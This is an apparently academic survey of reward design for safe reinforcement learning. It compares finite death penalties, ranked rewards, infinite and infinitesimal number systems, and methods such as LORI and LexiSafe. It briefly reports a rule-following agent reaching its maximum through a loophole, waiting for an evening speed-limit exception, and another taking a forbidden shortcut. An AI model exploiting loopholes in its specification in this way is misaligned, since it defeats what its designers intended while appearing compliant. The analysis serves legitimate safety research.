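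In 2017 Wirth and colleagues noted that comparisons involving high-risk courses of action might need extra weight to prevent major accidents, and that existing methods weighted all comparisons equally. In the logistic model, extra weight has the same effect as extra comparisons, so it increases d but leaves its value just as arbitrary.

The model also has the problem of the surgeon's list. If experts prefer each procedure to the next 95% of the time, the model needs a gap of ln 19 (about 2.9) between consecutive procedures, which Proposition 5 rules out.

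Such technical choices affected a real reward in the sepsis study by Tan and colleagues. Their grades rank every death below every survival, so every comparison between the two favours survival. During training, they penalised the squared reward at each step. Afterwards, for numerical stability, they capped the most extreme 1% of rewards at each end and compressed the rest into the range from −1 to 1. A course has at most 18 steps, so without discounting, the total rewards of two courses can differ by at most 36 points. The learned reward had a rank correlation of −0.57 with deaths, somewhat weaker than the −0.64 for a reward based on survival alone. That loss may be acceptable because the learned reward also measures recovery, but its size depends partly on settings unrelated to how bad death is.

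### Asking about risks

Experts cannot show how much risk they would accept by comparing finished courses of treatment. A doctor who considers death 10 times as bad as a complication gives the same answers as one who considers it a million times as bad, because both always prefer the complication to death.

We could tell them apart by asking for comparisons between lotteries, as in the standard gamble. For example, we could ask a doctor to choose one of two operations for the next 1,000 patients. Operation A would kill 10 of them, while operation B would kill 20 but help the survivors more. If the doctor maximises expected reward, choosing A means M is above 3,910, and choosing B means it is below. Asking about other risks would narrow the range. We could then use the logistic model to estimate M from where the answers change, and λ would matter much less.

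If a doctor refuses every added risk, however small, no finite M fits, because this preference violates the continuity axiom.

Asking experts to compare whole policies comes closer to asking them about risk. Fürnkranz and colleagues describe a method by Riad Akrour and others that does this, probably by showing experts sample courses. But a few sample courses can't show the difference between a 1% and a 2% risk of death, so the experts would also need to see the probabilities.

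### Several ranked rewards from comparisons

A learner can also fit several reward functions in order of priority. Hüyük, Zame and van der Schaar (2022), in *Inferring Lexicographically-Ordered Rewards from Preferences*, introduce a method called LORI that does this. For each reward function rᵢ, the probability that x is significantly better than y is:

1 / (1 + e^−αᵢ(rᵢ(x) − rᵢ(y) − εᵢ))

Here εᵢ is a threshold below which differences tend not to count, and αᵢ sets how consistent the judgements are. If neither course is significantly better on the first reward, the preference depends on the second, and so on. LORI estimates the rewards and thresholds together, so the designer doesn't have to know in advance which objective comes first.

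The thresholds stop tiny differences in the first objective from overriding everything else, but Hüyük and colleagues show that they can create cycles. For example, suppose differences of less than one percentage point in the risk of death don't count, and three treatments have risks of 1%, 1.6% and 2.2%, with better recovery at each higher risk. The 1.6% treatment beats the 1% one on recovery, and the 2.2% treatment beats the 1.6% one on recovery, but the 1% treatment beats the 2.2% one on risk.

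Hüyük and colleagues tested LORI on a different cancer simulation, with chemotherapy either on or off at each of 20 steps. The first objective was to keep the average white blood cell count, a measure of toxicity, at 5 or more. The second was to keep the tumour small. The simulated clinicians followed the best policy half the time and chose at random otherwise. LORI learned from 1,000 comparisons between the resulting courses of treatment, and they compared it with two methods that learn a single reward.

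| Method | Preferences predicted correctly | Wins against the clinicians' policy |
|---|---|---|
| LORI, two ranked rewards | 92.4% | 71.5% |
| T-REX, one reward learned from comparisons | 89.1% | 65.7% |
| Bayesian method, one reward learned from the clinicians' choices | 88.1% | 65.6% |
| Best possible policy | – | 75.1% |

The comparisons came from a ranked model of the same form as LORI's, which gave LORI an advantage. When Hüyük and colleagues generated them from a single weighted reward instead, LORI and T-REX predicted almost equally well, at 96.9% and 97.0%. Ranking therefore helped when the objectives had an order and did little harm otherwise. But no patient could die in this simulation, so it does not test how LORI would handle death.

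Hüyük and colleagues used about 2.45 million observed preferences over which of 4,070 patients in the United States should get an available liver. They measured need by how soon a patient would die without a transplant, and benefit by the extra days of life a transplant would bring. With T-REX, one day of need always counted as much as 1.6 days of benefit. With LORI, need came first, and Hüyük and colleagues conclude that no benefit can outweigh a difference in need of more than 65 days.

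LORI's printed numbers don't quite support this. Its first reward is 0.0139 × need + 0.0001 × benefit, so one day of need still counts as much as 139 days of benefit. If one patient's need is greater by 75 days, about four extra years of life for the other patient would bring the difference in this reward back below the threshold, and the choice would then depend on benefit. The method can find a strong priority, but small weights like this one can keep it from being absolute.

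Adding death as the top objective would also bring back part of the earlier problem. Experts would always prefer survival, so the size of the first reward's gap between survival and death would again depend on regularisation. This arbitrary gap would no longer determine how much other reward could outweigh death, but it would determine which differences in risk the agent ignores. If the agent ignores differences in expected reward below ε, it ignores differences in risk below ε divided by the gap. With ε = 0.1, the smallest difference in risk that counts is one percentage point if the gap is 10, and a tenth of a percentage point if the gap is 100.

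Hüyük and colleagues describe LORI as the first method, to their knowledge, to learn general ranked rewards from comparisons alone. A later paper, *Beyond Scalar Rewards*, identifies a condition under which preferences need ranked rewards, and *On Generalizing Preference-based Reinforcement Learning to Multi-Objective Problems* (2026) addresses learning from comparisons with several objectives. *Learning the Value Systems of Agents with Preference-based and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) learns a separate reward for each value from judgements of how much better one course of action is than another. It then assumes that an agent's overall goal is a weighted sum of these rewards, so enough of any other value can still outweigh a death.

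## Rewards from number systems that contain infinities

Alexander's other solution keeps numerical rewards but takes them from a number system with many infinite amounts. Death can then be infinitely bad while a 2% risk of death is still twice as bad as a 1% risk, which a single −∞ cannot express. He considers formal Laurent series, hyperreal numbers and surreal numbers. Formal Laurent series are the simplest and are enough for the medical examples. The main drawback is that the standard proofs that agents learn correctly no longer apply.

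### Formal Laurent series

A formal Laurent series is a sum of powers of a symbol ε, each with a real coefficient:

aₙεⁿ + aₙ₊₁εⁿ⁺¹ + aₙ₊₂εⁿ⁺² + …

Here n is an integer, possibly negative. The series can have infinitely many terms, but it must have a lowest power of ε. An example is −2ε⁻¹ + 5 + 3ε, where 5 is the coefficient of ε⁰. Ordinary real numbers are the series with only an ε⁰ term.

To compare two series, we find the lowest power of ε at which their coefficients differ. The series with the larger coefficient there is the larger one. Under this rule, ε is positive but smaller than every positive real number, ε⁻¹ is larger than every real number, and ε⁻² is larger than any real multiple of ε⁻¹.

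Expected values need only two kinds of arithmetic. To add two series, we add the coefficients of each power, and to multiply a series by a probability, we multiply every coefficient by it. If death has a reward of −ε⁻¹, operations A and B have these expected returns:

A: 0.99 × 10 + 0.01 × (−ε⁻¹) = −0.01ε⁻¹ + 9.9

B: 0.98 × 50 + 0.02 × (−ε⁻¹) = −0.02ε⁻¹ + 49

The agent chooses A because its coefficient of ε⁻¹, −0.01, is larger than B's, −0.02. With a reward of minus infinity, the two operations tied. Raising B's benefit to 50 million would not change the choice, but if B's risk of death fell to 1%, the ε⁻¹ terms would be equal and the agent would choose B for its greater benefit.

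These number systems can also represent the surgeon's endless list. Procedure i can have a reward of −i, which keeps a gap of 1 between consecutive procedures, and death can have a reward of −ε⁻¹, which is lower than all of them. In the two-button task, a blue reward of ε⁻¹ stays infinite under discounting, because 0.99ⁿ⁻¹ × ε⁻¹ is larger than any real number however long the wait.

### The same thing as a vector

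If every reward has the form aε⁻¹ + b, we can write each one as the pair (a, b). We add and average these pairs entry by entry and compare them lexicographically. Death becomes (−1, 0), the same vector as in the example with the cents. More generally, if several series all start at the same power of ε and we keep the first k terms of each, we get vectors of k real numbers in lexicographic order.

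Laurent series offer more than vectors only when someone multiplies two series together or needs infinitely many terms. Reinforcement learning multiplies rewards by probabilities, discount factors and step sizes, which are normally all real numbers. With a fixed number of priority levels, Laurent series therefore lead to the same choices as ranked rewards. Both also have the drawback that even a tiny difference in the risk of death overrides any finite benefit.

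The problem of choosing M can return as well. If death is the only infinite outcome, it makes no difference whether its reward is −ε⁻¹ or −5ε⁻¹. But if the designer considers a permanent coma infinitely bad too, someone has to decide how it compares with death. Suppose death has a reward of −ε⁻¹. If a coma has a reward of −0.5ε⁻¹, the agent treats two comas as equal to one death. If a coma has a reward of −ε⁻² instead, the agent accepts any risk of death to reduce the risk of a coma.

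### Alexander's case for larger systems

Alexander accepts that Laurent series should be enough to express a penalty for death, but he thinks they are still too limited for AGI. His argument is the same as the one against the real numbers, except that infinite leaps replace significant steps.

He writes a ≪′ b if some infinite sequence starts at a, rises by a significant step each time, and stays significantly below b. Among Laurent series, for example, 1 ≪′ ε⁻¹, because every term of the sequence 1, 2, 3, … is significantly below ε⁻¹. A structure is semi-Archimedean if every infinite sequence x₀ ≪′ x₁ ≪′ x₂ ≪′ … eventually rises significantly above any given item in the structure.

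His Theorem 11 states that Laurent series are semi-Archimedean. He first shows that no leap can end at a negative number, so every item after the first is zero or more. He then shows that each leap from there lowers the series' lowest power by at least 1. If a series starts at ε⁻⁵, six leaps from 1 are enough to pass it.

Mathematical theories are not semi-Archimedean. In the theory-writing task, the theory y proves the consistency of each theory on an infinite list of weaker ones. Adding to y the statement that y is consistent starts a second infinite list, which has its own theory above it, and so on. A stronger theory proves the consistency of every theory on all these lists. If the theories above the successive lists earn ε⁻¹, ε⁻², ε⁻³ and so on, the reward for this stronger theory must exceed all of these powers, and no Laurent series is that large.

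This conclusion depends heavily on how Alexander defines "significantly less" for Laurent series. He requires real numbers to differ by at least r, but for Laurent series he compares only the first nonzero terms. If these terms have different powers, the smaller series is significantly less. If they have the same power, their coefficients must differ by at least r. Under this rule with r = 1, the series 0 is significantly less than 0.001, but −0.02ε⁻¹ is not significantly less than −0.01ε⁻¹, even though the difference is infinite.

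Theorem 11 is false if we only require a difference of at least r, as with the real numbers, because the sequence ε⁻¹, 2ε⁻¹, 3ε⁻¹, … increases by an infinite amount at every step but never passes ε⁻². Even two levels are then enough to make every gap in the surgeon's list infinite. We can multiply the list's halving rewards by ε⁻¹, which gives −0.5ε⁻¹, −0.75ε⁻¹ and so on, with death at −2ε⁻¹. The agent still makes exactly the same choices as with the original real-valued rewards.

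A fixed minimum gap means little in a system with infinities, because changing the unit can produce one. Alexander's definition prevents this, but it also treats an increase in the risk of death from 1% to 2% as insignificant. Theorem 11 is correct as he states it, but it is weak evidence that Laurent series are too limited.

### Hyperreal numbers

Logicians build each hyperreal number from an infinite sequence of real numbers. The sequence 1, 2, 3, … gives an infinite number ω, and 1, 1/2, 1/3, … gives the infinitesimal 1/ω. Two sequences represent the same number if they agree at a "large" set of positions. A free ultrafilter defines which sets are large. For every set of positions, either the set or its complement is large, but not both. These assignments must be consistent with each other, and no finite set can be large.

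Some comparisons depend on this choice. Forethought's *Evaluating the Infinite* (2025) gives the example of 1 − 2 + 3 − 4 + …, whose running totals are 1, −1, 2, −2, 3, −3, …. The sum is ω/2 + 1/2 if the odd positions form a large set and −ω/2 if the even positions do, so an agent offered this sum as a reward could not tell whether to want it.

Logicians have proved that free ultrafilters exist but that nobody can exhibit one. Alexander concludes that this severely limits the practical use of hyperreal rewards, and may rule it out entirely. The obstacle applies to the hyperreal system as a whole. Numbers such as −0.01ω + 9.9 compare the same way under every free ultrafilter, and a program can store them easily, but a designer who uses only such numbers is in effect using ranked vectors again.

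Hyperreals are not semi-Archimedean, so Alexander thinks they are useful for proving general theorems about agents. In 2019 he used free ultrafilters to compare how well deterministic agents maximise their rewards, and he later realised that he had essentially reinvented the construction of the hyperreals.

He also thinks that intelligence may be non-Archimedean, in which case Proposition 5 rules out any accurate real-valued measure of machine intelligence. He has proposed measuring the intelligence of one idealised kind of machine with computable ordinals, the ordinals that a program can describe, instead of real numbers.

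### Infinite totals and infinite outcomes

Forethought's paper uses hyperreals to value endless streams of benefits without discounting. A stream of 1 per step is worth ω, 2 per step is worth 2ω, and 1 per step starting one step late is worth ω − 1.

In the two-button task with blue payments of a million, this method gives pressing red for ever a value of ω. Pressing blue for ever is worth about 1,000,000 × log₂ ω, which is infinite but smaller than any fixed fraction of ω. The best plan is again to switch to red after press 1,048,576, which is worth ω + 19,951,424. An ordinary sum would give all three plans the value +∞.

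These infinities come from adding up infinitely many finite amounts, whereas Alexander's blue payment and an infinite penalty for death are each infinite on their own. Forethought acknowledges that its theory does not show which value to give an indivisible part whose value is infinite. The theory also does not directly cover sums of rewards that are themselves infinite.

The same paper notes that infinite values conflict with the continuity axiom, and suggests either giving up the axiom or allowing infinitesimal probabilities. The second option works for the gamble on two cents. If death is worth −ω, the gamble breaks even when the probability of death is 1/(ω + 2), which is positive but smaller than any positive real number. Someone who refuses to risk death for a cent at any positive real probability could therefore still satisfy the revised axiom. Infinitesimal probabilities make this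 preference easier to describe, but they give no reason to hold it. Forethought also concedes that its approach is fanatical, meaning that it ranks any positive real probability of an infinitely valuable outcome, however small, above every finite outcome.

### Surreal numbers

John Conway discovered the surreal numbers while studying two-player games such as Go. The surreals contain all the well-known extensions of the real numbers, including Laurent series and hyperreals, and can be constructed without a free ultrafilter. In *Convergence on surreals* (Mező, 2012), a surreal number is a string of plus and minus signs whose length can be any ordinal. The number 3 is three pluses, and ω is an endless row of pluses.

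A computer can't store an endless string, so it needs a finite description of the string and rules for calculating with such descriptions. Alexander says that using any but the most trivial surreal numbers would require sophisticated machinery for symbolic logic. He suggests that an agent use only a computable part of the system, built in levels that correspond to the computable ordinals. But no program can list the codes of all computable ordinals, so any particular agent would be unable to use some levels and could not make sense of tasks with rewards from them.

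Alexander still considers surreals the most promising option for AGI, though he hesitates to call them practical. He hopes they might help combine symbolic logic with statistical learning. However, the limit on computable agents weakens his case against real-valued rewards. If every possible AGI fails to understand some rewards, then an agent that can't receive certain rewards might still be an AGI.

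### Sequences that no longer converge

Proofs that agents learn correctly rely on the completeness of the real numbers, which means that every nonempty set with an upper bound has a least upper bound. In *Real Analysis in Reverse*, Propp (2012) recalls Richard Dedekind's proof that the reals are essentially the only ordered number system with this property, so every system with infinite amounts lacks it. Among Laurent series, for example, ε⁻¹ is an upper bound for the whole numbers, but so are ε⁻¹ − 1 and ε⁻¹ − 2, and there is no least one.

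Alexander's proof that real-valued rewards cannot fit the surgeon's list uses a least upper bound. Any number system that can fit the list must lack completeness, the property that every nonempty set with an upper bound has a least upper bound.

With these rewards, the best value an agent can approach may not exist. Suppose an agent can choose among options worth 1/2, 2/3, 3/4 and so on. With real numbers, it can get as close to 1 as it likes, so the value of its situation is 1. Among Laurent series, 1 − ε, where ε is infinitesimal, is also above every option, and so is 1 − 2ε, so there is no least upper bound to serve as the value. Mező quotes the same observation about surreal numbers, that this sequence does not have 1 as its limit because many numbers lie between the sequence and 1.

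Learning is also harder in these number systems, because it approaches its answers by ever smaller corrections. Propp explains that a sequence of Laurent series converges only if the part with negative powers eventually stops changing and each later coefficient does too. The sequence 1, 1/2, 1/4, … does not converge to 0, because every term is larger than the infinitesimal ε. A step size of 1/n does not converge to 0 either, for the same reason.

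Suppose an agent earns 1 at every step and γ is 0.5. Its return should be 2, but the running totals 1, 1.5, 1.75, … never come within an infinitesimal ε of 2. An agent that knows the rules of the task can still find the value by solving v = 1 + 0.5v, but one that relies on repeated updates never reaches it.

Hall (2011), in *Completeness of Ordered Fields*, reports that most other forms of completeness also fail in non-Archimedean systems. One that can hold is Cauchy completeness, which means that every sequence whose terms eventually get closer together than any positive amount has a limit. This is little help here, because the terms of 1, 1/2, 1/4, … never get closer together than ε. According to *Analysis on Surreal Numbers* (2013), the surreals lack even Cauchy completeness, because some Cauchy sequences of surreals approach a gap between numbers.

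### Q-learning one coefficient at a time

The simplest fix is to treat each coefficient as an ordinary real number and check its convergence separately. The running totals above then converge to 2, because their ε⁰ coefficient converges to 2 as a real number. In Q-learning, the agent keeps a separate table for each coefficient. If the reward for death is −ε⁻¹ and there is no discounting, the correct entry in the ε⁻¹ table is minus the probability of death.

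The update rule still averages the old entry and the new estimate. The best action in lexicographic order always has the highest first coefficient, so the first table gets exactly the same updates as the table of an ordinary agent that receives −1 for a death and 0 otherwise. It therefore also converges under the conditions that Watkins and Dayan gave.

The second table can fail because of the step that picks the best action in the next state. In ordinary Q-learning, small errors in the entries cause only a small error in their maximum, but in lexicographic order, a tiny error in the first coefficient can cause a large error in the second. Suppose two treatments in the next state both carry a 1% risk of death, and their second coefficients are 9.9 and 49.5. If the agent estimates the risks at 0.999% and 1.001%, it picks the first treatment and passes back 9.9 instead of 49.5. More data makes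 the errors smaller, but the order of the two estimates can keep changing.

The problem disappears if one action in each state has a strictly lower risk than the others. Once the first table is accurate enough, the agent's choice stops changing, and the second table can converge too. Exact ties are also harmless if the tied actions never lead to death, because their first coefficients can stay at exactly 0. The simulated cancer trial meets neither condition, because in its last month all doses that leave some tumour behind carry the same positive risk of death. An agent that learns these risks from data would rarely estimate them to be equal.

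As with minus infinity, early bad luck is hard to overcome. Suppose the agent's estimate for operation A is 10, the step size is 0.1, and a patient dies. The new estimate is 9 − 0.1ε⁻¹. Each later survival shrinks the infinite part by a tenth but never removes it, so the agent ranks operation A below any operation that has not yet caused a death, however many patients then survive it. With a finite penalty, enough survivals would bring the estimate back up.

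Some algorithms avoid these difficulties by learning the ranked objectives in other ways, and *Lexicographic Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* proves that its algorithms converge to the right policies.

### A working agent

At least one working agent has used rewards of this kind. It comes from engineering research on ordered numbers with infinite and infinitesimal amounts. (Work such as *Learning with the p-adics* (Martins, 2025) uses "non-Archimedean" in a different sense, for a way of measuring distance between p-adic numbers, which, as Hall notes, cannot form an ordered system at all.)

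*Numerical Non-standard Calculus* (Fiaschi, 2023) describes an agent that learns to land a simulated spacecraft in Lunar Lander, a standard test. The agent uses numbers from Alpha-Theory, an approach to the hyperreals that *Non-standard analysis revisited* (Benci, Cococcioni and Fiaschi, 2022) presents as easier for practitioners. The program writes each number in powers of an infinitesimal η, which plays the role of ε, and keeps only three coefficients. It has to cut numbers off because division can produce an infinite series. For example, 1/(η⁻¹ + 1) equals η − η² + η³ − ….

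The agent's reward is:

flight + landing × η + efficiency × η²

The agent's objectives, in order of priority, are controlled flight, landing correctly, and saving fuel. It estimates Q-values with a neural network instead of a table. Fiaschi compared four versions of it with two ordinary agents that used a weighted sum of the same objectives.

| Agent | Successful landings | Standard deviation | Time per training step |
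|---|---|---|---|
| Best agent with infinitesimal rewards | 87.5% | 5.1 points | 19.58 ms |
| Best agent with a weighted sum | 75.0% | 26.1 points | 3.73 ms |

All four versions with infinitesimals landed more often than both ordinary agents. But the best one took about five times as long per step, and about 3.6 hours to train instead of just over half an hour. In *Numerical Non-Archimedean Calculus*, Fiaschi (2023) also worked on a preliminary design for hardware that would calculate with such numbers directly.

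The comparison included no agent that learned the three objectives as an ordinary ranked vector, so the improvement may come from the ranking, or from the weights chosen for the ordinary agents, rather than from the number system. The experiment still shows that agents can learn usefully without a convergence proof. Neural networks that estimate Q-values generally lack such proofs with real-valued rewards too.

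Fiaschi's reward uses infinitesimal amounts for the lesser objectives instead of an infinite penalty. Only the unit differs, since dividing the whole reward by η² makes flight infinitely important and changes no choices. The more important difference from the medical examples is that the spacecraft receives information about its first objective at every step, while a surgeon's agent would learn about death only when a patient died. Nobody appears to have published a test of infinite rewards in a task like surgery.

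## Ranked rewards: safety first, everything else second

A designer can put safety first without infinite numbers by giving the agent two ordinary rewards and ranking them. In surgery, the first reward could be −1 if the patient dies and 0 otherwise, while the second scores everything else. In such a task, called a lexicographic MDP, the agent compares policies by their expected return on the first reward and uses the second only to break ties. Policies almost never have exactly equal risks of death, so the second reward has almost no influence unless the designer lets the agent ignore small differences in risk.

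### How the agent chooses

If a death counts as 0 on the second reward, the two operations have these expected returns:

| | First reward (safety) | Second reward (benefit) |
|---|---|---|
| Operation A | −0.01 | 9.9 |
| Operation B | −0.02 | 49 |

The agent chooses between them in three steps:

1. It learns a separate Q-value for each action on each reward.
2. It finds the best value on the first reward and discards every action that falls short of it by more than a tolerance τ.
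3. Among the remaining actions, it takes the one with the best value on the second reward.

If τ is 0, the agent discards operation B in step 2 and never compares the benefits. With more than two rewards, it repeats step 2 for each reward except the last.

In a task with several decisions, the Q-learning update for the second reward has to change too. The highest value in the next state may belong to an action that the agent will discard as too risky, so the update uses only the actions that remain after step 2.

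Gábor, Kalmár and Szepesvári published an algorithm of this kind in 1998, with a tolerance of zero. In 2015 Wray, Zilberstein and Mouaddib gave a method for tasks with known probabilities, which allows each objective some slack. *Lexicographic Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (2022) extended the approach to modern learning algorithms. The designer doesn't need to know in advance how safe the system can be, as they would to set a limit on risk, but the method doesn't keep anyone safe during learning.

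The 2022 paper's convergence proof requires τ to be positive but smaller than the gap between the values of any two actions in the same state. Taken literally, this condition excludes exact ties, so the proof would cover only tasks in which the second reward never matters. The condition presumably refers to the smallest nonzero gap. Even then, as the paper acknowledges, a designer generally can't know this gap beforehand.

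### When preferences call for two rewards

*Beyond Scalar Rewards* (2025) works out which preferences a ranked reward expresses. It keeps the axioms of completeness, transitivity and independence, and adds an axiom called memorylessness. Under this axiom, past events do not affect preferences about the future, except that some events, such as death, end the task and make everything afterwards irrelevant. Preferences satisfy these four axioms if and only if the utility of a history that begins with event e and continues with h has the form:

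u(e, then h) = r(e) + Γ(e) × u(h)

This resembles the formula for ordinary rewards, except that r(e) is a list of rewards and the discount factor is a matrix, Γ(e). The matrix allows higher-ranked values to affect lower-ranked ones, but not the reverse.

The result does not fix the number of rewards in the list. Under a further axiom, Safety First, any lottery with a positive chance of one particular unsafe outcome, such as death, is worse than every lottery without it. If continuity still holds among the safe outcomes, and at least two of them differ in value, two rewards are necessary and sufficient. As in the example with the cents, the unsafe outcome has utility (−1, 0), and each safe outcome has utility (0, b), where b is its benefit.

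Safety First and independence together imply that operation A is better than operation B, although Safety First alone seems not to apply, since both operations carry a risk of death. Operation A has a 1% chance of death and a 99% chance of a benefit of 10. Operation B has a 2% chance of death, which we can split into two 1% chances, and a 98% chance of a benefit of 50. Independence allows us to remove the 1% chance of death that they share. The remaining choice is between a certain benefit of 10 and a gamble with a 1 in 99 chance of death, and by Safety First the certain benefit is better.

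Anyone who accepts these axioms must therefore minimise the risk of death even when no option is safe. A patient might find it reasonable to refuse any risk when a safe option exists, but much less reasonable to choose a slightly lower risk regardless of everything else when all the options are dangerous. That patient would have to give up either Safety First or independence.

For a course of events with several steps, the paper derives these two values:

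First value: u₁(h)

Second value: (1 + u₁(h)) × r(e) + γ(e) × u₂(h)

Here u₁(h) is minus the probability of death in h, so 1 + u₁(h) is the probability of survival. The agent counts a reward only if the patient survives to the end. If a patient is cured in month three and dies in month five, the course has the value (−1, 0), the same as if the patient had died in month one.

So the date of a death makes no difference. This is tolerable in a six-month trial, where the first value is minus the probability of dying within six months. But over a whole lifetime, every policy ends in death and has value (−1, 0), so the agent has no reason to prefer one to another. The more general formula allows a discount on the first reward, which makes later deaths less bad. But discounting brings back a rate of exchange, because at γ = 0.99 two deaths 69 steps from now count about as much as one today.

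*Beyond Scalar Rewards* also extends an important property of ordinary rewards to ranked ones, proving that a policy in a finite task is optimal from every starting state if and only if it always takes an action with the highest Q-value in lexicographic order. At least one such policy needs no randomness or memory of past states. In tasks with a fixed limit on risk, by contrast, the best policy may have to choose actions at random.

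The proof assumes that the agent discounts every reward, but the formula with a single unsafe outcome does not discount deaths. This mismatch is harmless in a task with a fixed end, such as the cancer trial, because the agent can calculate the best actions by working backwards from the last step.

### Why ties are rare

An example in the same paper shows how ranked rewards are supposed to work. An agent moves between states for four steps, and each dangerous state carries a 10% risk. From one starting point, the agent gives up a high reward because the other direction is safer. From another, it heads for the high reward because both directions are equally safe. They tie because the example gives every dangerous state exactly the same risk.

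Risks that an agent estimates from data are rarely equal, even when the true risks are. Suppose operations A and B both have a true risk of 1%, with benefits of 10 and 50 as before. The agent should choose B because its benefit is larger. If the agent estimates each risk from 10,000 patients, the two groups have the same number of deaths in only about 3% of such studies. In the other studies, one operation looks slightly safer, and half the time it is A, so the agent chooses the wrong operation in about 49% of all studies.

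More data makes this slightly worse. With a million patients per operation, the estimates are ten times more precise, but exact ties are ten times rarer, so the agent is wrong almost 50% of the time. One additional death in either group can flip the choice.

An agent with a finite penalty is much less sensitive to errors in the estimated risks. With a penalty of M = 1,000 and data from 10,000 patients per operation, the estimated difference in risk is typically off by about 0.14 percentage points. This error changes the comparison by 1.4 points, while the benefits differ by 39.6 points.

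### What a tolerance costs

The usual cure is a tolerance above zero. With the original risks of 1% and 2%, the choice depends on its size:

| Tolerance | Operations left after step 2 | Choice |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | A | A |
| 0.5 percentage points | A | A |
| 1 percentage point | A and B | B |
| 2 percentage points | A and B | B |

A tolerance of one percentage point or more doubles the patient's risk of death for a benefit. The designer, who wanted to avoid assigning death a finite value, still has to choose a number for the acceptable extra risk.

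This number is also cruder than M. The agent acts as if M were 0 when the risk is within the tolerance, and as if M were infinite when the risk exceeds it. If operation B's benefit were 10.2 instead of 50, the agent would still choose it, because 0.98 × 10.2 is slightly more than 9.9. But if B's risk were 2.1%, no benefit would be large enough. Few people who accept some risk for a benefit would want the weight given to that risk to jump from zero to infinity at a single point.

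The choice can also depend on options that the agent does not take. The three treatments described earlier have risks of 1%, 1.6% and 2.2%, with better recovery at each higher risk. With a tolerance of one percentage point, the agent chooses the 1.6% treatment. If the 1% treatment becomes unavailable, the agent switches to the 2.2% treatment, because it measures the tolerance from the safest option left.

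In a task with many decisions, the extra risks add up. *Lexicographic Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* proves that the eventual loss on the first reward is at most τ/(1 − γ). At γ = 0.99, a tolerance of 0.1 percentage points per decision allows a total loss equivalent to 10 percentage points.

A tolerance only moves the sensitivity to estimation errors to actions whose extra risk is close to τ. With 10,000 patients per operation and a tolerance of exactly one percentage point, the agent would choose operation B in about half of all studies.

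A designer could still defend a tolerance as an allowance for uncertainty in the data, not a judgement about the value of life. With 10,000 patients per operation and risks near 1%, a difference of less than about 0.3 percentage points could easily be due to chance, so it makes sense to ignore it. But by this argument, the tolerance should shrink as the data improve, and the second reward then loses its influence again. A tolerance that stays fixed after the risks are well known is a judgement about how much risk is acceptable.

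### How recent systems create ties

Ties are common if the first reward is a whole-number count. Alcaraz (2026), in *What if Pinocchio Were a Reinforcement Learning Agent*, uses such a count to train agents to follow rules. Software representatives of interested parties, such as a taxi company and the police, argue about whether a rule applies in the current situation. The agent receives −1 on its first reward if it breaks a rule that applies, and a separate reward for its task. In one example, a self-driving taxi wants to pick up a customer where stopping on the road is forbidden:

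| Action | Expected violations | Expected task reward |
|---|---|---|
| Stop on the road | 1 | 100 |
| Drive on at 30 km/h | 0 | 40 |
| Drive on at 50 km/h | 0 | 60 |
| Drive on at 70 km/h | 1 | 80 |

Two actions tie at zero violations, so the agent chooses between them by task reward and drives at 50 km/h.

Alcaraz tested the method on a simulated 10-by-10 grid, with two million learning steps. In one version, the agent earned 77 points, and the most it could earn without a violation was 79. In another, it earned the maximum of 140.5 without breaking a rule. Putting the rules first made the agent obey them as written, but it reached that maximum partly by using a loophole, waiting until evening, when an exception to the speed limit applied.

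He also proposes a tolerance, because learned values such as 0.999 and 0.998 may differ only because learning is unfinished. In a test with a tolerance of one violation, the agent took a forbidden shortcut across the pavement for a higher reward, while the strict agent did not. Another suggestion is to set the tolerance at a percentage of the range between the best and worst available actions. At 10%, an agent with only operations A and B would choose A, because the tolerance would be 0.1 percentage points. Adding a third operation that kills half its patients raises the tolerance to 4.9 percentage points, and the agent switches to B.

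A pass-fail test creates ties as well. In *Lexicographic Multi-Objective On-Policy Distillation*, Jang, Campos and Qi (2026) trained a language model with about 30 billion parameters to put correctness first, good reasoning second and brevity third. Each answer goes to a specialised teacher model for the first requirement it fails, so training works on brevity only if the answer has passed the tests for correctness and reasoning.

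With two teachers, the model kept all the specialists' gains in accuracy and reasoning quality, and 46.9% of the gain in brevity. With four teachers, it kept about 90% of the gain in accuracy, compared with about 57% for the next best method. Jang and colleagues call their method a heuristic and do not claim that it finds the best policy in lexicographic order.

A third way to create ties is to sort harms into a few grades. In *An Approach to Hinton's Mother-Child Proposal* (Balogh, 2026), a simulated agent has its own task but must also bring people water. An action scores 1 if it leads to no harm, 0.2 if someone may go without water for too long, and 0 if it may poison someone. The score reflects the worst harm that the agent cannot rule out, even if it acts well afterwards. The agent may take only actions that score at least 0.5, or the highest-scoring ones if none reaches 0.5. It chooses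 among these based on its own reward.

Because neighbouring grades are at least 0.2 apart, errors below 0.1 in the learned scores never lead the agent to a worse grade than necessary. This fixes the instability well, but it does so by ignoring probabilities. Operations A and B can both kill, so both would score 0, and the agent would choose B because B offers more benefit, even if B killed half its patients.

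### LexiSafe

Some tasks need a first reward that varies continuously. *LexiSafe* (Yang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) trains agents on existing records, without new trials. One phase of training reduces a safety cost, and the next increases the reward. A multiplier penalises the cost to prevent the second phase from undoing the first. The multiplier rises while the cost is above a chosen limit κ and falls while the cost is below it.

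They compared LexiSafe with five other methods on twelve simulated robot tasks. Only LexiSafe and two of the others stayed within the limit on every task. The table gives their average results, with costs scaled so that the limit is 1:

| Method | Reward, five Safety Gymnasium tasks | Cost | Reward, seven Bullet Safety Gym tasks | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LexiSafe | 0.79 | 0.65 | 0.61 | 0.50 |
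| LSPC-O | 0.77 | 0.15 | 0.54 | 0.23 |
| FISOR | 0.46 | 0.14 | 0.40 | 0.01 |

LexiSafe had the highest average rewards of the three, but also the highest costs. A strict safety-first ranking would put FISOR first. Yang and colleagues treat every cost below the limit as equally safe. So despite its name, LexiSafe in effect maximises reward within a cost limit, and someone has to choose κ.

A second version handles several ranked costs. In a driving simulation, it brought crashes under their limit first, then speeding, and then raised the reward. When speeding was ranked first, it brought speeding under its limit before crashes. For comparison, the researchers trained agents on a weighted sum with a weight of 1 for speeding and weights from 10 to 5,000 for crashes. None of these agents reliably stayed within the limits, and larger crash weights did not reliably reduce crashes.

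This is evidence that a large penalty does not guarantee safe behaviour when an agent learns from fixed records. A finite penalty might still specify the goal correctly, because the difficulty may lie in the learning. LexiSafe also had an advantage because its multipliers adjusted during training, while the weights in the sums stayed fixed.

### What a few levels can express

Two ranked rewards, like Laurent series, are enough for the gamble on two cents, the two buttons and the surgeon's endless list. For the surgeon's list, procedure i can have the rewards (0, −i) and death can have (−1, 0).

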